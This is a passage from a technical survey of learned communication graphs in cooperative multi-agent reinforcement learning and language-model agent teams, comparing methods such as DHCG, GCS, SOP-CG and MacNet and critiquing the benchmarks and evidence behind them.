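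Agents on the same loop always lose all links to one another, because they reach the same teammates and the same teammates reach them, which makes their scores equal. The projection therefore cannot decide which of two agents on a loop should go first. If every agent can reach every other, as in unconstrained attention, all scores are equal and the projected graph is empty. Liu and colleagues require the proposed graph to contain some correct ordering information, which the penalty has to supply.

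DHCG then adjusts the weights W to raise the critic's estimate while keeping the scores fixed. Finally, it trains the attention network to reproduce the projected graph by minimizing the squared difference between them. After training, the team uses the attention network's output, which may contain a loop because the network only imitates a DAG.

### Limiting loops and depth together

*GCS* (Ruan, Du and colleagues, 2022) also penalizes loops, but trains the graph by a more direct form of trial and error. A graph generator reads the agents' observations, gives each possible link a probability, and samples a graph from these probabilities. Agents choose their actions in the order the graph sets, each seeing its parents' actions. Training raises the probability of graphs that lead to high returns, and the generator and the agents' policies learn at the same time.

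GCS limits both loops and depth. For loops, it uses the penalty of Zheng and colleagues. For depth, it penalizes the sum of all entries of Wᵏ, where W holds the link probabilities and k is a chosen number. If this sum is zero, no path has k links, so the longest path has at most k − 1 links, not k as Ruan and colleagues state. A zero sum also makes the first penalty redundant, because a graph with a loop has paths of every length.

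Both penalties apply to the link probabilities, not to the graph the team samples from them. If agent 1 links to agent 2 with probability 0.9 and agent 2 links back with probability 0.1, the loop penalty is only 0.008, but 9% of the sampled graphs contain the loop. Chen and Zhang object that GCS does not guarantee a DAG. It has to prune the remaining loops with fixed rules, which block the gradient and can harm performance.

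Ruan and colleagues tested depth in a game with ten agents. Each agent has a private resource between 0 and 0.2 and multiplies it by an integer it chooses from −10 to 10. The reward is highest when the ten products add up to about 5 or −5, so the agents have to agree on a sign as well as an amount. Performance improved as the depth setting rose to k = 5 and declined at 8 and 9. Ruan and colleagues suggest that long chains of dependence make the best policy harder to learn.

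They then deleted links at random from a trained team's graph, which had about 28 links, and compared it with a fixed DAG with 28 links and the same depth. The table shows the average reward per episode over 1,000 test episodes.

| Links deleted | Fixed graph | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.3 | 41.6 |
| 1 | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| 3 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 5 | 36.9 | 39.4 |
| 7 | 30.8 | 37.9 |
| 9 | 29.3 | 36.0 |
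| 15 | 25.8 | 30.5 |
| all | 26.2 | 26.1 |

With all links intact, the fixed graph performed better. The learned graph did better when three to 15 links were missing, perhaps because its agents had trained with changing sets of parents. With every link gone, the two performed about equally. This comparison measures tolerance for lost links, which Ruan and colleagues call stability, but not whether training converges or gives similar results across runs. In their navigation and football experiments, with ten seeds per task, GCS matched or beat VDN, QMIX and two graph-based methods.

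### Building the order into the graph

Chen and Zhang avoid penalties on loops altogether by generating only graphs that cannot have them. Any DAG has a topological order, so it can be written as an order plus a choice of forward links. Their network outputs these two parts separately:

G = Πᵀ U Π

The permutation matrix Π encodes the order of the agents, and U is a matrix of zeros and ones whose nonzero entries all lie above the diagonal, so no link can point backward in the order, whatever the network outputs. For example, if the order for three agents is 2, 3, 1, and U links the first position to the second and the second to the third, the graph is 2 → 3 → 1.

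Both parts are discrete, so Chen and Zhang train them with smooth approximations. They use Gumbel-softmax for the links, as HiComm does for its choices. For the order they use a related technique, Gumbel-Sinkhorn, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a table of scores until it is close to a permutation. The gradient can then flow from the agents' policies back into the graph, so training adjusts the graph together with the policies and the graph does not need a value of its own.

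The same setup can thin out the graph during training by adding a penalty α × |ρ − η|, where ρ is the share of possible links in use, η is a target share and α sets the strength. On the two StarCraft maps, η started at 1, so that agents learned to use one another's actions, and then fell in steps to 0. Finally, α rose tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 on 6h_vs_8z and from 0.05 to 0.5 on MMM2, until no links remained and the agents acted independently.

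Performance fluctuated in the second phase but stayed well above that of policies that had always been independent. The sharp drop and recovery on 6h_vs_8z came in the third phase. As the links disappeared, agents increasingly relied on teammates they could see, so the network seems to have kept useful links longest.

Chen and Zhang fixed the order on these maps, so the network learned only which forward links to use, and the graph remained acyclic. *Graph-GRPO* (2026) also uses a fixed order, for teams of language models. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) trains the links in such teams by Q-learning.

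### Directed links without an order

A learned directed graph can contain cycles. *Bridging Training and Execution via Dynamic Directed Graph-Based Communication* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced TGCNet, in which a gate decides for each ordered pair of agents whether a message passes. The two directions are gated separately, so two agents can message each other and form a cycle. The link matrix starts with ones everywhere except on the diagonal, which gives the graph as many cycles as possible. In the StarCraft battle visualized in the paper, the team is fully connected at the first time step, uses fewer links at the next, and uses more again when enemies come into view.

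Like ExpoComm, TGCNet can tolerate these loops because its messages carry only what agents have observed and done so far. On three StarCraft maps, a fully connected version reached about the same final performance, though it learned more slowly on one map. Choosing links in this test reduced the number of messages but did not improve decisions.

The methods differ in what they choose and in how firmly they exclude loops:

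| Method | What the team chooses | What trains the choice | Can loops occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOP-CG | Pairing or tree | Q-learning, with a maximum over graphs | No, not even in the skeleton |
| DHCG | Weights of directed links | A critic that scores graphs | Rarely, since the network only imitates a DAG |
| GCS | Directed links, drawn at random | Returns, with penalties on loops and depth | Yes, before pruning |
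| Chen and Zhang | An order and forward links | Gradients from the agents' policies | No directed loops |
| TGCNet | Directed links | Gradients from the Q-function | Yes, without restriction |

### What flexibility costs

A graph that changes with the situation can be sparse at every step and still cover many interactions over an episode. With 20 agents, SOP-CG can choose a different 19 of the 190 possible links at each step, depending on which agents need to coordinate. *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* notes that learning the graph avoids relying on a fixed graph specified by a designer, which can be brittle. It also notes that learned graphs need a lot of experience to settle and that it is hard to tell why they link particular agents.

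Choosing the graph also takes computation and communication that the final graph does not show. SOP-CG has to compare payoffs for all 190 pairs to pick 19 links. DHCG compares every agent's query with every other agent's key, and TGCNet's gates use information from all teammates before closing any links. The generators in GCS and in Chen and Zhang's method take everyone's observations as input. These exchanges can be small, and a central computer may handle them, but in a distributed team they add traffic that the number of chosen links leaves out.

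Learning the graph also creates a new source of non-stationarity. Consider the two predators again, with a penalty of 5. Suppose predator 2 copies predator 1's choice when the graph contains the link 1 → 2, and otherwise catches one time in five. If the link is present in a share g of decisions and predator 1 doesn't know when, catching is worth

10g − 2(1 − g) = 12g − 2

to the team, and not catching is worth −(1 − g). Catching is the better choice only if g is above 1/11. While the graph is still changing, the value of catching can drift anywhere between −2 and 10, although predator 2's policy never changes.

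Predator 1 could avoid this drift if it knew whether predator 2 would see its action. In GCS and in Chen and Zhang's method, an agent's policy receives its parents' actions but no information about which agents will see its own. Seeing a teammate's action removes some non-stationarity, but this lack of information reintroduces part of it.

Learning to choose the graph is also non-stationary. DHCG's critic evaluates a graph by the returns it leads to, and these change as the agents learn to use it. A useful link can look worthless early in training because the receiver ignores it, and the network may drop the link before the receiver learns to use it. SOP-CG is less affected because its value function takes the joint action as an input, and the graph has no effect on the reward once that action is given. Its problem is overestimation, which relabeling corrects.

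Chen and Zhang's schedule reduces the risk of dropping links too soon, since agents first learn with a dense graph and lose links only later. In their two-agent game, the changing graph may even have helped by widening exploration. In Ruan and colleagues' ten-agent game, however, the fixed graph performed better as long as all links were intact. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of drift. One could isolate it by freezing the learned graph generator partway through training and comparing the agents' further progress with that of a team whose generator keeps learning.

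The benefit of learning an order depends partly on how different the agents are. Zhang and colleagues, who trained the five-agent hunting teams with DAGs of depth 2, shuffled the order of the agents in each learned graph but kept the number of links the same. This made little difference when the agents were identical, but teams whose agents had different roles took much longer to finish. The learned order had closely matched those roles. If they did not retrain the agents after shuffling, part of the slowdown may come from agents facing an unfamiliar order.

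## Which tasks reward a constrained graph

The shuffling test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a constrained graph can matter a lot in one task and hardly at all in another. Much depends on whether the task punishes failed attempts to cooperate and whether the graph links the agents that need each other. The benchmark also matters, because some popular ones require very little communication.

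### Penalties for acting alone

The clearest gains come from tasks that penalize an agent for acting without its partner. Liu and colleagues trained eight methods, with five seeds each, for a million time steps on a hunting game in which eight predators can make at most four catches, for a best return of 40. At a penalty of 2 for a lone catch, the four methods that learn payoffs for pairs of agents all learned the best policy: value-based DHCG, SOP-CG, the complete-graph method of Böhmer and colleagues, and CASEC, which keeps only the links whose payoffs vary most. QMIX, MAPPO, MAT and policy-based DHCG, which don't learn pairwise payoffs, all failed.

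Having agents announce their actions in order, as MAT and policy-based DHCG do, was not enough here. Liu and colleagues attribute this to poor equilibria. Both versions of DHCG learn their graphs the same way, so the pair payoffs probably explain the difference, although they also use different learning algorithms.

At a penalty of 5, the choice of graph mattered more. The complete-graph method failed, CASEC and SOP-CG learned slowly and became unstable, and value-based DHCG did best by a wide margin. A complete graph over eight predators has 28 links, but at most four pairs can catch prey at once, so leaving links out seems to help when mistakes are heavily penalized. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of loops, because CASEC and SOP-CG had similar trouble even though only CASEC's graphs can contain them.

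Fernandez and Asher (2024), in *Multi-Agent Synchronization Tasks*, tested the penalty directly in a six-action version of the game, training ten models per condition. They compared the complete-graph method with DICG and QGNN, which pass messages through graph neural networks and do not use max-sum. With a penalty of 2, the complete-graph method learned to catch prey in pairs and outperformed the other two. Without any links, all the methods failed. Without the penalty, all three learned to catch in pairs.

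Fernandez and Asher conclude that the penalized game requires communication. But removing the links from the complete-graph method also removes the pair payoffs and leaves VDN, so the test cannot separate the effect of communication from that of the pair payoffs. They did not run the unpenalized game without links, so it is unclear whether that game needs them.

The complete-graph method failed when each prey took three predators to catch. Early in training, a random teammate tries to catch one time in six, so a predator that tries to catch earns the team an average of 10 × 1/36 − 2 × 35/36, or about −1.67. When two predators are enough, the average is exactly 0. Fernandez and Asher also point out that pair payoffs cannot fully describe a reward that depends on three agents. If the payoffs exactly fit every outcome except a successful catch (0 if no predator tries and −2 if one or two do),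 each attempt must be worth −2 and each pair of attempts 2. Three attempts then total 3 × (−2) + 3 × 2 = 0 instead of 10. Values of −2 and 3 would rank the triple attempt first, but they would misstate the penalty for failed attempts, which make up nearly all early experience.

Pair payoffs can work for groups larger than two when the penalty for failing to coordinate is small. In the one-step game of Yang and colleagues, where an agent loses only 0.5 by acting alone, SOP-CG's trees coordinated groups of three and, in a further test with 20 agents, groups of four.

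Fernandez and Asher also tried a version in which two partners must choose different capture actions, and the complete-graph method did much worse. Agents that choose simultaneously may break the tie between the two possible assignments differently. A directed link could prevent this, but Fernandez and Asher tested no method with directed links.

Small changes in a game's rules can reverse a result. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduces DICG and reports that it solves a penalized game with eight predators and eight prey. According to the paper, a catch in that game requires two predators next to the prey, and agents can often see where their teammates are. In Fernandez and Asher's game, both predators must also choose to catch at the same moment, and neither can observe the other's choice in advance.

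A sparse graph can also make a penalized task less reliable. Böhmer and colleagues trained eight runs for each graph on their version of the game. Every run with the complete graph solved it, but with a line, ring or star, some runs succeeded and others failed completely. Predators keep changing partners as they move, and a fixed sparse graph leaves out most of the possible pairs.

### Graphs that fit the task

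A fixed graph can still do well if it links the right agents. Yang and colleagues tested SOP-CG on the six tasks of the Multi-Agent Coordination (MACO) benchmark, with teams of 5 to 20 agents, and plotted the medians of five seeds per task. SOP-CG beat VDN, QMIX, CASEC and the complete-graph method on three of the six tasks, and its lead was greatest on the two with the largest teams. In Pursuit, where they doubled the benchmark's usual numbers to 20 predators and 10 prey, SOP-CG's shortfall from the best possible return was less than half that of any other method. In Sensor, where 15 sensors in a 3×5 grid have to scan targets together with their neighbors, SOP-CG earned more than twice as much as the next best method.

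Yang and colleagues also tested the method of Böhmer and colleagues with a fixed line graph and with a fixed star graph. The line did well on Sensor, where the sensors are numbered in grid order and the line links each one to the next. If the numbers run along the rows, 12 of the line's 14 links join side-by-side sensors. The star did well on Disperse, in which 12 agents repeatedly choose among four hospitals, only one of which needs staff. Yang and colleagues suggest that these graphs either match the task or encourage an efficient strategy, but they did not test which. Both graphs did poorly on the other tasks.

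Whether pairings or trees did better also depended on the task. Pairings did best on Pursuit, where a catch takes two predators. Trees did best on Tag, where ten agents try to surround three faster opponents and a pairing cannot represent how the whole group has to move. In one episode of Tag, the agents first formed three groups around the three opponents. When only one agent could see two of the opponents at once, most of the others linked to it.

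In *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2025) reran eight earlier methods on four MACO tasks with four seeds each. Their method, DMCG, learns several patterns of links for spreading information and then uses pair payoffs over the complete graph. The table shows final scores for DMCG and five of the earlier methods. GACG and VAST sort agents into groups.

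| | Gather, 5 agents | Disperse, 12 agents | Pursuit, 10 agents | Hallway, 12 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMCG | 98% | −1.4 | 4.6 | 99% |
| Complete graph | 78% | −2.0 | 4.4 | 98% |
| DICG, attention links | 97% | −0.4 | 0.0 | 82% |
| CASEC, sparse links | 67% | −1.8 | 3.5 | 5% |
| GACG, two groups | 83% | −1.0 | 0 | 2% |
| VAST, two groups | 85% | −3.0 | 0 | 0% |

On Disperse, attention links and one of the grouping methods beat the complete graph. On Hallway, where every member of a group has to reach the goal at the same time, the sparse and grouped methods almost always failed. Both grouping methods also scored nothing on Pursuit, possibly in part because they split the ten predators into two groups when each catch takes only two predators.

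The complete graph nearly matched DMCG on Pursuit with ten predators but did much worse than SOP-CG with 20 predators. The two studies used different code and rules, so this is only weak evidence that the complete graph falls behind as the number of agents grows. It does fit the finding that max-sum picks the best joint action less often as a complete graph grows. Gupta and colleagues did not test SOP-CG or DHCG.

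They also tried giving DMCG sparse starting graphs on Gather, where five agents must all reach the same one of three places and only those that start nearby know which is best. Lines, stars, rings and kites gave lower final scores than complete graphs. A mixture of shapes did better than one shape used throughout. Doubling the rounds of payoff messages from 8 to 16 did not help. A team has little reason to drop links in a task like this, because everyone needs the same information and must make the same choice.

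Liu and Li tested their method, which changes how agents are grouped, in a hunting game with 5 predators on a 10×10 grid and 10 on a 20×20 grid. It did well on both, while CommNet and IC3Net, which learns when agents should communicate, coordinated much worse on the larger grid. The larger game has twice as many predators but four times the area, so each predator has fewer teammates nearby. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of team size from the effect of distance between teammates.

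### Identical agents and specialists

Zhang and colleagues compared communication graphs for identical agents and for agents with different roles, running each trained team for 100 episodes. In both tasks, five agents share a 10×10 grid, each agent sees only one cell in any direction, and episodes last at most 80 steps.

| | Identical agents: steps | Messages | Different roles: steps | Messages |
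|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned DAG | 16.31 | 97.86 | 20.43 | 138.47 |
| HetNet | 14.33 | 249.34 | 25.87 | 434.62 |
| MAGIC | 13.51 | 331.02 | 38.76 | 1,257.42 |
| IC3Net | 25.62 | 343.31 | 52.63 | 842.08 |

HetNet and MAGIC both finished slightly sooner than the learned DAG when the agents were identical. When the agents had different roles, HetNet took longer than the DAG, although HetNet was designed for such teams.

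They also compared the learned graph, which had a depth of 2, with dense DAGs of depth 1, 2 and 4. Greater depth helped moderately when the agents were identical and substantially when they had different roles. A DAG over five agents can have at most 6 links at depth 1, 8 at depth 2 and 10 at depth 4, so the deeper graphs probably also carried more messages. The test therefore does not show how much of the gain came from greater depth and how much from more links.

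Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how agents use messages. Identical agents mostly use them to see more of the grid, while specialists depend on one another's work. PMAT's larger gain on the mixed-unit map MMM2 fits this explanation. However, the study is small and does not report how many training runs it used. Its 100 episodes measure a trained team's average performance, but not whether retraining would produce the same ranking.

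### Tasks with an order of their own

Some tasks have an order that exists before agents learn to communicate. *Learning Multiple Coordinated Agents under Directed Acyclic Graph Constraints* (Jang, Klabjan et al., 2023) studies tasks done in stages, such as production in a factory where one machine needs parts from another. The stages form a DAG, in which a link from one subtask to another means that actions in the first affect the second. This graph describes the task and does not determine who may message whom. Only the final stages earn a reward, so agents in the early stages get little feedback on how well they did.

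The method adds a learned leader and a learned reward distributor. The leader sends each agent a short list of numbers at the start of every period, and the agents learn what these signals mean. At the end of the period, the distributor divides bonuses among the final stages. Each stage keeps a share and passes the rest back along the links to its suppliers.

Jang and colleagues prove that the total value of the agents' bonuses cannot exceed the true value of the team's behavior if rewards are never negative and the shares of each final reward add up to at most 1. Under these conditions, raising the total value of the bonuses raises a lower bound on the true value. They acknowledge they have not shown that the learned bonuses satisfy the condition on shares. Rewards can also be negative in two of their test tasks, which subtract costs for storage and for unmet or excess production.

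The experiments used three artificial tasks: a factory with four agents, a delivery network with five, and a game in which prey lead one another away from predators. They also tested the trained agents on 1,000 scheduling scenarios in a purpose-built simulator of an Intel packaging and test factory with more than 75 stations, ten operations and 35 product types. One agent handles each group of stations that performs the same operation, which implies about ten agents.

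| | Artificial tasks: gain over sharing the team reward | Intel simulator: gain in completion rate over a single controller |
|---|---|---|
| Agents share the team reward | 0% | 46.4 points |
| With the leader | 5.6% | 52.9 points |
| With the reward distributor | 56.0% | 49.4 points |
| With both | 82.4% | 52.9 points |

On the artificial tasks, most of the benefit came from the distributor, the component that uses the DAG. In the Intel simulator, the leader alone did as well as both components together (p = 0.555). The leader sends signals directly to every agent, so its messages form a star. In the simulator, the full method also beat two general techniques for dividing a team's reward by much less (19.2% and 4.4%) than on the artificial tasks (132.7% and 89.3%).

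The study therefore shows that an existing order can help divide up a reward, at least in small artificial tasks, but it does not test whether messages should follow that order. A natural experiment would compare the leader's signals with a setup in which each stage announces its decision to the stages it supplies. The study also does not report the number of training runs.

### DHCG against fixed graphs

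Liu and colleagues tested DHCG's learned graph by replacing it with a line, a ring, a star, a random graph and two kinds of attention. They ran five seeds on four StarCraft maps, and DHCG did best on all of them. They attribute this to its adaptability and its lack of loops, but the fixed graphs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of loops. The table describes three of the fixed graphs for a team of ten.

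| | Linked pairs | Directed loops | Loops in the skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Line" | 45 | none | yes |
| Ring | 10 | yes | yes |
| Star | 9 | only with two-way links | none |

Value-based DHCG adds up payoffs over unordered pairs, so the "line" has the same set of payoffs as the complete graph of Böhmer and colleagues. Comparing the line with DHCG therefore mostly compares a dense graph with a sparser one.

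Neither kind of loop explains the results on its own. The "line" has no directed loops and the star has no loops in its skeleton, but Liu and colleagues report that neither graph performed well on most of the maps. They suggest that the "line" contains redundant links.

The attention graphs are not a clean comparison either, because they differ from DHCG in density and training as well as in loops. A better test would reverse one arrow of the ring, which would remove the directed loop but keep the same ten linked pairs. Any change in performance would then be much easier to attribute to the loop. Deleting one link instead would give a real line, which has no loops even when direction is ignored.

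### Benchmarks that need little communication

A weakness of these tests is that agents can do well on many StarCraft maps without reacting to the battle, because every battle on a map starts with the same units in the same places. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) showed this in *SMACv2* by training teams whose agents could see only the time step and their own number. These agents could only learn which actions tend to work at each moment. The approach failed completely on just four maps. The table shows the results for the maps that Liu and colleagues used.

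| Map | Agents | Can a team learn to do well without seeing the battle? |
|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 9 | yes, as well as teams that see it |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | yes |
| MMM2 | 10 | yes, with QMIX |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 | yes, with QMIX |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | no |
| corridor | 6 | no |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | no |

Teams can learn three of the four maps in DHCG's comparison of graphs without observations, and the same is true of both maps on which Yang and colleagues tested SOP-CG. On DHCG's fourth map, 5m_vs_6m, the ring, star and random graphs did poorly. Liu and colleagues mention a large gap between DHCG and the attention graphs on 10m_vs_11m and MMM2, but not on 5m_vs_6m. They also compared DHCG with other communication methods on 2c_vs_64zg, where the team has only two agents, so a DAG can contain at most one link.

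A team that can win with a memorized sequence of actions does not need messages during the battle. Links may still help it find that sequence during training, which would fit Chen and Zhang's result that agents trained with a dense DAG kept an advantage after losing all their links. Better results on such maps are therefore evidence of better learning, but not evidence that agents need to communicate in battle. The evidence for DHCG is stronger on corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where it also did best.

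Ellis and colleagues add that units on these maps see so far that teammates can already see most of the same relevant information. That puts methods that exchange observations, such as CommNet and TarMAC, at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues found that these methods performed poorly on StarCraft and concluded that agents need to share intentions, but this may not hold for tasks in which agents see very different things. Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 in response, a benchmark that randomizes the units and their starting positions and can hide enemies from most of the team. Liu and colleagues published DHCG after SMACv2 was released but tested it on the original maps.

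Good results on StarCraft also may not carry over to other tasks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven methods on fully cooperative tasks such as warehouse work, cooking and foraging. Many methods that lead on StarCraft and simulated football did worse than standard methods on these tasks. None of the eleven lets agents send each other messages while acting, so the study does not test communication graphs. Its foraging tasks would suit such a test, because agents must search a large grid together and then collect food at the same moment.

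The teams in most of these experiments are also small. DHCG's largest had 12 agents. Liu and colleagues left out Sensor, the MACO task with the largest team (15 agents), and did not try the 20-predator version of Pursuit that Yang and colleagues used. Both groups present their benchmark results as learning curves without tables of final scores, so it is hard to tell how large the gains are. Evidence for larger teams comes from other kinds of graph, such as LSC's leaders in a battle with 64 agents and the exponential graph that Li and colleagues tested with up to 100. Those graphs carry what agents have seen and do not set an order for decisions, so it is unclear whether a learned DAG of intentions would help teams of that size.

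## Communication graphs in teams of language-model agents

Tests with larger teams now often use language models as agents. Bei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Graphs Meet AI Agents* that these differ from the agents covered so far mainly in training. Developers have to train a reinforcement-learning agent separately for each task, while a language model can use general knowledge from its pretraining to take on a new task without more training. The agents in these teams exchange text, and the communication graph mostly determines who reads whose text while they work.

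The burdens of messages, rounds and busy leaders still apply, and may be greater for language-model agents, because each message takes up part of the receiving model's context window and the model's owner pays to process it. The case for steadier training applies only partly. If no agent learns during the task, teammates' policies don't change, so the usual source of non-stationarity is missing. Learning stability matters only in studies that train something, often a small network that picks the links. Message stability here means whether a discussion settles on an answer.

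### Reaching agreement with 4 to 100 agents

In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) changed the communication graph and kept the model, prompts and scoring the same. They used AgentsNet, a set of puzzles in which agents can write only to their neighbors. In one puzzle, all agents have to agree on a value (consensus). In others, each agent has to choose a color that none of its neighbors has chosen, or pair up with one of them. The teams had 4, 8, 16, 50 or 100 agents.

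Agents reached consensus consistently only on the fully connected graph. The table compares this graph with three sparser ones at 100 agents. A small-world graph has mostly local links plus a few shortcuts, and a scale-free graph has a few agents with very many links.

| 100 agents | Consensus | Rounds | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | yes | 3 | 2.6 million | 922 s |
| Scale-free | no | 11 | 5.7 million | 733 s |
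| Hierarchy | no | 15 | 8.3 million | 959 s |
| Small-world | no | 15 | 10.7 million | 1,010 s |

The fully connected graph also used the fewest tokens (the word pieces that models process), even though it has 9,900 links. If each agent calls the model once per round, three rounds take 300 calls, while 11 rounds take 1,100 and 15 take 1,500.

The three rounds were a limit set by Orogat and colleagues, not a measure of how quickly the agents agreed. They allowed 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the graph's diameter, which is 1 for a fully connected graph. This gave the sparse graphs enough rounds for information to cross the whole team and return. A simple program could have reached consensus on any of the graphs in D rounds by having each agent adopt and pass on the value of the lowest-numbered agent it had heard of. The links therefore allowed clusters to merge, contrary to Orogat and colleagues'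 explanation that they could not. More likely, the agents failed to find or follow a relay scheme, which a fully connected team does not need.

The fully connected graph did badly at other tasks. In the pairing puzzle with 50 agents, it scored 0.24, against 0.68 for the scale-free graph and 0.80 for the hierarchy, although it had only three rounds while they had 11 and 13. In leader election, where the team must choose one agent, it succeeded only at very small sizes. Orogat and colleagues nevertheless recommend full or nearly full connection for leader election. Sparse graphs did well at coloring because each agent needs to know only what its neighbors chose. The three sparse graphs in the table scored 0.97 or 0.98 with 100 agents.

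Orogat and colleagues ran each setup once, so the results do not show how much repeated runs would differ.

### Passing a draft along a directed acyclic graph

*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) presents MacNet, a method that organizes agents as a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Each node has an actor that writes or revises a draft, and each edge has a critic that comments on the draft and asks for changes. The agents work in topological order and pass on only the latest draft, not the conversation behind it. As a result, in the densest DAG, the amount of text the last agent must read grows linearly with the number of nodes instead of quadratically. Because the graph has no cycles, a draft never returns to an earlier agent and the process ends without a separate stopping rule.

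The tests used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, with about four points per graph. The table shows scores between 0 and 1 for a single agent and four of the six shapes.

| | Knowledge questions | Programming | Software projects | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.354 | 0.610 | 0.722 | 0.617 | 0.576 |
| Chain | 0.663 | 0.372 | 0.806 | 0.590 | 0.608 |
| Tree | 0.342 | 0.488 | 0.804 | 0.772 | 0.602 |
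| Densest DAG | 0.683 | 0.512 | 0.779 | 0.553 | 0.632 |
| Random DAG | 0.688 | 0.524 | 0.805 | 0.591 | 0.652 |

The random DAG, made by deleting links from the densest one, had the highest average and took about 52% less time than the densest DAG. But the best shape depended on the task, and all six shapes did worse than a single agent on the programming test.

The direction of the links also mattered. Graphs in which one draft branches out to several agents did much better than the same graphs with their links reversed, where one agent has to merge several drafts. This fits the idea that combining reports is the hard part of a leader's job.

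As the graphs grew from 1 to 64 nodes, quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveled off. The researchers suggest about 16 nodes as a reasonable size. They describe collaboration among more than a thousand agents, but that count includes the critics. The densest directed acyclic graph with 64 nodes has 64 actors and 2,016 critics.

More model calls alone do not explain the gain. When the researchers gave other methods the same number of calls and took a majority vote, the vote added only 0.9% and stopped helping at about eight agents. Length may explain part of the gain, since drafts became 7.5 times longer between 1 and 16 points, and longer drafts do better on some of the measures.

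MacNet was tested only on DAGs, so its results do not show that avoiding loops helped. A fair test would let some drafts return for another revision while keeping total computation the same. *AnyMAC* (2025) is closer to this setup. Instead of using a fixed graph, a trained network picks the next agent and the earlier messages it should read, and can pick the same agent again. The agent at each turn reads only messages from earlier turns, so the graph still has no loops if each turn is a separate node.

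### A coordinator who checks the work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents send their work to an aggregator that joins the pieces without checking them. In a centralized team, a coordinator assigns the work and reviews it. In a decentralized team, every agent debates with every other. A hybrid team has a coordinator plus some direct links between workers. The comparison used 260 setups, covering six sets of practical tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total reasoning budget as the single agent.

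| | One agent's success | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Using a team with a coordinator instead of a single agent raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. Financial questions divide well, because one agent can read company filings while another searches the news. Making an item in Minecraft takes a few steps that depend on each other, and one agent can do them all by looking up the recipe and placing the materials. A team used much of its budget on messages about those steps.

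Kim and colleagues estimate an error amplification factor from the tokens in the teams' logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The factor was 4.4 for centralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for decentralized teams and 17.2 for independent agents. The study is often read as evidence that coordinators contain errors, but these figures do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of a team's failed tasks to a single agent's at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply ratios of 1.18 for independent agents, 1.01 for centralized teams and 0.98 for decentralized teams, so by this measure a coordinator did no better than open debate. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification factor did not significantly predict success (p = 0.658).

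The results do not favor DAGs either. The independent team is a DAG of depth 1 and did worst on five of the six sets of tasks, probably because its aggregator only joins the agents' reports and does not check them. A DAG in which a later agent reviews earlier work might do better.

Kim and colleagues found that centralized web-research teams did better with a weaker model coordinating stronger workers than with a stronger model coordinating weaker workers. A coordinator handles the most traffic, but it may not need the best model.

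They also found that teams tend to bring no benefit once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but the evidence for an exact threshold is weaker than that figure suggests. Their strictest statistical test supported the finding that teams do better on tasks that a single agent also does well. The separate finding that extra agents help less as the single agent gets better was only suggestive after a correction for testing many factors at once.

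### What large groups come to agree on

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, studied how estimates change in groups of language models. Agents estimated the probability that a claim was true, read another agent's view and updated their estimate. Eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters produced 73,080 such estimates.

The language models often violated the usual assumption in theory about opinions on networks that agents average their neighbors' views. Depending on the model, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the other agent's view. In groups of 12 real agents, the gap between the most extreme estimates grew in 6% to 26% of rounds, which cannot happen if every agent averages.

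The communication graph had little effect on the group's final belief. Switching among a complete graph, a ring, a star and a small-world graph moved the group's final estimate for false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured updates, the graph's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average. Four of the eight models led their groups to accept false claims. The wording of messages mattered more than the graph, and changing only the wording moved one model's final average from 0.30 to 0.61.

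In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested whether a whole population of agents settled on one word, which is not what was measured in the work they seem to disagree with. In their game, two agents at a time each say one of two words and score if the words match. They simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents with choice probabilities taken from four larger models, including GPT-4o.

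For three of the four models, the fully connected graph was fastest and a random graph with four neighbors per agent was slowest, taking up to 12 times as long. Adding a few links per agent removed most of this delay. In a population of 10,000 agents using one of these models, every word pair took at most 1.8 times as long with 16 neighbors per agent as with the 9,999 of full connection. The graphs had no consistent ranking for the fourth model.

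In one unusual case, a model's fully connected population never settled on either word for two of the word pairs, but a sparse graph led to agreement on one of them. Agents in the sparse graph met the same partners repeatedly, which let neighbors build up matching habits. The benefit disappeared when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every meeting.

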